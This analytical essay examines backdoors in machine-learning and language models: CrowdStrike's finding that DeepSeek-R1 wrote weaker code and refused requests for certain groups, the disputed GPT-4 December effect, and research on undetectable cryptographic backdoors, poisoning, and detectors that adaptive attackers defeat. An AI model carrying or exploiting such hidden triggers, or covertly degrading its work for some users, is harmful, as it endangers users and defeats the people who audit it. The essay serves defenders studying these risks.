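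Other observations make chance a less likely explanation. CrowdStrike asked DeepSeek-R1 several times to build a website for a Uyghur community, using a prompt with several of the suspect phrases. Every version had severe security flaws, and 35% stored passwords insecurely or without any protection. In one, anyone could open the administrator's page without logging in. When the testers asked for a football fan club website instead, the flaws were much less serious. The comparison is informal, since CrowdStrike doesn't give the number of attempts or a rate for the football site.

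The model also refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China. It often wrote a detailed plan in its reasoning and then refused in its answer. CrowdStrike ran the published weights without DeepSeek's app or any outside filter, so it concluded that the refusals came from the weights.

CrowdStrike thinks a side effect of political training is more likely than sabotage, though it can't determine the cause. Chinese law requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values". Training the model to comply could have taught it negative associations with certain groups, which could have affected the code it wrote. CrowdStrike compares this to emergent misalignment.

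This explanation is plausible but untested. CrowdStrike found similar and often stronger biases in a smaller model, a version of Llama that DeepSeek had trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers. The biases can therefore pass from one model to another through ordinary training data, whether or not someone planted them. Researchers could test the explanation by training a model without these biases only to follow the political rules, then measuring whether its code for the named groups gets worse.

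The grading model's 91% accuracy comes from a sample of only 85 answers. Code written for a Uyghur organisation may also contain the word "Uyghur", and CrowdStrike doesn't say whether it removed such words before grading. If these words affected the grades, they could account for part of the difference. A replication could replace the names with neutral ones before grading, or grade the code with a program that checks for specific vulnerabilities.

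Press coverage used stronger language than the study. VentureBeat wrote that DeepSeek was "weaponizing Chinese regulatory compliance into a supply-chain vulnerability", which suggests an intention that CrowdStrike considers unlikely. The advice to a programmer in Tibet is to test the model on the prompts it will actually receive, whether or not the vulnerability is deliberate. The distinction matters a great deal to DeepSeek, because a deliberate vulnerability would be an attack on its users.

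### GPT-4 in December

A much weaker claim about a conditional fault circulated in December 2023. Users had complained that GPT-4 was getting lazy, and some suggested it had learned from its training text that people do less work in December. The developer Rob Lynch tested this by giving GPT-4 Turbo the same programming task with either a May or a December date in the system prompt. The answers averaged 4,298 characters for May and 4,086 for December, a difference of about 5% that Lynch called statistically significant. The researcher Ian Arawjo tried to reproduce the result and found no significant difference.

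The failed replication is a good reason not to believe the claim, but it doesn't prove that the date had no effect. If answer lengths had a standard deviation of 700 characters, detecting a 212-character difference with 80% probability would take about 170 answers for each date, and a smaller replication could easily miss it. A significant result for one task and two months is also weak evidence about December in general. A better test would use many tasks and all 12 months, and check whether shorter answers were worse.

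Even if the effect had been real, it would not have been a backdoor, since nobody had suggested that OpenAI planted it. It also would not have explained the complaints well unless the complaining users' system prompts contained the date.

### Why a trigger can look like an ordinary feature

In both cases, the suspected trigger was something a model could have learned by accident. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that a defender cannot distinguish such features from planted backdoors without making assumptions about the data or the attack.

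Two examples from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, support the argument. In one, the researchers pasted computer-generated hats onto some of the cat pictures and left the labels unchanged. A classifier trained on these pictures became more likely to answer "cat" when someone added a hat to a picture of something else. The hat worked as a backdoor trigger, even though every poisoned picture was correctly labelled and the collection could have included cats in hats without any tampering.

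In the other example, adding a tennis ball to a picture made a classifier predict "tennis ball", with no change to the training data. An attacker could use the ball like a planted trigger, although it is only a strong feature of its class. A detector that flags every such feature will raise false alarms on clean models, but ignoring them all would miss backdoors like the hat.

Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that every defence depends on an assumption that an attacker can break. Some defences assume that the trigger is small, but an attacker can use a larger one, such as a hat. Others assume that poisoned examples produce unusual activations, but an attacker who knows this can design examples that don't. Others assume that poisoned examples never help the model with clean inputs, but they can help if they are correctly labelled.

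The assumption they prefer is that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training data. They measure a feature's strength by how much one more training example containing it changes the model's output on other inputs with the same feature:

strength at k = output with k + 1 examples − output with k examples

One more picture of a dog breed that appears in only a few pictures can help the model a lot, while one more picture with grass in it changes very little. A feature is strong if one more example of it makes a large difference, and a trigger should be strong because an attacker wants a large effect from few examples. Khaddaj and colleagues argue that if some natural feature is even stronger, it would make a better trigger than the planted one, so a defence would have no basis for picking the planted one.

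Their method needs the training data, so a company can use it on its own fine-tuning documents but not on a downloaded model whose data is secret. The argument does not rule out comparing the suspect model with a clean reference model. A tennis ball should affect both models, whereas a hat planted as a trigger should affect only the suspect. This comparison assumes that the reference is clean, and it would fail if the attacker had poisoned both models.

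### Backdoors that are provably undetectable

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves a different kind of limit. In its example, a bank pays an outside firm to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The firm secretly keeps a key that lets it change a few details of any application, such as the last digits of the amount, so that the model approves it. The question is whether the bank can discover the backdoor before it uses the model.

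If the bank can only send inputs and read outputs, the firm that built the model can hide a backdoor in any classifier by using a digital signature. The backdoored model treats part of each input as a message and another part as a possible signature for it. It runs the original classifier unless the signature is valid, in which case it gives the answer the firm wants. The firm can build the public key for checking signatures into the model, but producing a valid signature requires the secret key.

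Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, without the secret key, no efficient method can find even one input on which the backdoored and original models differ. The proof assumes that there are one-way functions, which are easy to calculate but infeasible to reverse. Nearly all modern cryptography depends on the same assumption. The backdoored model must also score as well as the original on any test a user can run, because a difference in accuracy would reveal an input where they disagree.

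This construction doesn't hide the signature check from someone who examines the weights. A bank that has the model's files might notice the extra machinery. The paper's other main result covers that case, but only for a much simpler kind of model, called random Fourier features. The model has the form

h(x) = sign of Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ))

where training sets the weights wᵢ, and the numbers in gᵢ and bᵢ are random. The dishonest firm runs the agreed training method on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. It draws them so that adding a secret key to the input shifts each term inside the cosine by about half a turn. Since cos(2π(a + ½)) = −cos(2πa), this reverses the sign of every term and therefore the model's answer.

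The tampered numbers look like ordinary random ones. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that if certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve, no efficient method can tell a backdoored model from a clean one, even with all the weights and training data. Many modern encryption methods rest on the same assumption. Goldwasser and colleagues also prove a similar result for another simple network with one hidden layer, assuming that it is hard to find a weak pattern in noisy data.

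Neither white-box proof covers a modern language model. The firm activates the backdoor by adding the same key to every input, so anyone who sees an input before and after the change can work out the key and reuse it. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether this backdoor would survive further training. Khilar cites later work that extends undetectability to larger image models, and another result, for a class of deep networks, that holds even against an investigator with unlimited computing power.

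The signature backdoor can survive further training. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to rebuild any neural network so that gradient descent doesn't change it at all. In practice this could give the attacker away, because an owner who fine-tuned the model would notice that it hadn't changed.

These results limit what the company can conclude from clean scans, but an undetectable backdoor can't explain its ten-point drop. The results also suggest a defence that doesn't depend on detection, in which the company supplies the random numbers and requires proof that its supplier used them in the agreed training method. Such proofs take much more computation than the training, and they don't help if the company relies on the supplier to choose the method.

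### Whether ordinary poisoning is easier to find

In all these proofs, the attacker can write the weights or choose the random numbers. An attacker who can only add bad examples to someone else's training data has less control. Goldwasser and colleagues suspect that backdoors made by data poisoning would not be undetectable in their strong sense.

Kaneko (2026) develops this into a proof in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*. The backdoored model has to learn, from labelled examples, a rule for deciding which inputs contain the trigger. If the victim's training can learn the rule, a defender with the same number of labelled examples can learn it by running the same training. If no efficient method can learn the rule, the poisoning fails. So an attacker can't use poisoned labels to install a working rule that a defender with enough labelled examples can't reconstruct.

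Kaneko tested this with sequences of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. Each rule multiplied the numbers by secret weights, added the results, divided the total by 1,024 and activated the backdoor if the remainder was at least 512. Only one secret position counted in an easy version, while all 16 positions had random weights in a hard version. Four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters learned from 10,000 examples with the trigger and 10,000 without it.

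With the easy rule, the backdoored models were correct on about 86% to 94% of new sequences, and the defender's copies on about 85% to 93%. With the hard rule, both stayed close to 50%, which is no better than guessing. The backdoored models had memorised many of their training examples, reaching 82% to 87% accuracy on the training set, but had not learned the rule. One of them produced the payload on 30% of inputs with the trigger and 30% of inputs without it. The trigger therefore made no difference, but the attack success rate alone would have suggested a weak backdoor.

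Kaneko got similar results for three published attacks, based on sentence structure, writing style and patterns of common words. The defender's accuracy was within two percentage points of the attacker's in each case.

The proof doesn't help the company find a backdoor it merely suspects, because the proof assumes that the defender already has many inputs correctly labelled by whether they activate the backdoor. Getting these labelled inputs is usually the hard part. The proof also covers only attacks in which the secret rule enters training through the labels, not those in which the attacker edits the weights or optimises the poisoned inputs.

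One of Kaneko's experiments measured how hard it is to get the examples. The trigger was a set of up to ten strings that all had to be present. The defender used a trigger-inversion method to find likely inputs and labeled them using the backdoored model's responses. With one or two strings, the defender needed no more examples than with perfect labels, but with three to eight, it needed roughly three times as many. With ten, most attempts failed even with 10,000 examples. The search also used the payload's exact text, which a real owner might not have.

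The result is therefore most useful after an attack. If the company finds the payload in its logs and can identify enough of the inputs that caused it, it should be able to learn the general condition and block new versions of the trigger. Khilar considers the success of reading triggers from weights a practical example of Kaneko's claim. But when Khilar let the attacker control training and penalise a high score on the detection statistic, the method failed on both backdoors tested, at every penalty strength. The triggers still worked every time, and clean accuracy didn't change. *SoK* found that only about 58% of defence papers consider an attacker who adapts to the defence, so many published detection rates may be too optimistic.

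### What each error costs

The company has to act on uncertain evidence, and the right action depends on the cost of being wrong. Let p be the chance that the model has a backdoor. Discarding the model makes sense if

p × cost of deploying a backdoor > (1 − p) × cost of discarding a sound model

At p = 15%, this holds if deploying a backdoor would cost more than 5.6 times as much as discarding a sound model. If a replacement would cost $50,000 and a successful attack $2 million, the company should discard the model whenever p is above 2.4%. The flagged model in the first example is well above that threshold. But if the scanner flags 40% of damaged clean models, p is only 2.2%, and the company should keep investigating. Testing the scanner on damaged clean models could therefore change the decision.

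Discarding a model that only suggests recipes requires a much higher p to justify than discarding one that can move money or change production code. The company can also reduce the harm from a missed backdoor, without knowing whether there is one, by restricting what the model is allowed to do, having a person approve risky actions and keeping logs of the model's inputs and outputs.

Accusing somebody of sabotage requires far stronger evidence than setting a model aside. An alarm that is wrong 85% of the time can justify no longer using a model, but it is far too weak to justify naming a culprit. A false accusation can ruin a supplier's business or an employee's career, and the company may face legal action. The company may also stop looking for the real cause, so that the next fine-tuned model loses ten points in the same way. It can replace the model at once and wait for evidence from training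 data and access records before it blames anyone.

The opposite mistake is to treat the drop in accuracy as the whole problem. The company might train its model on good examples, see the score return to 90% and deploy it. If the chance of a backdoor was 1% before the repair, it is still about 1% afterwards, unless there is reason to think the training would have removed it. The repair has also removed the symptom that made the company investigate, so nobody has an obvious reason to test the model for a trigger, and the attacker can choose when to use it.
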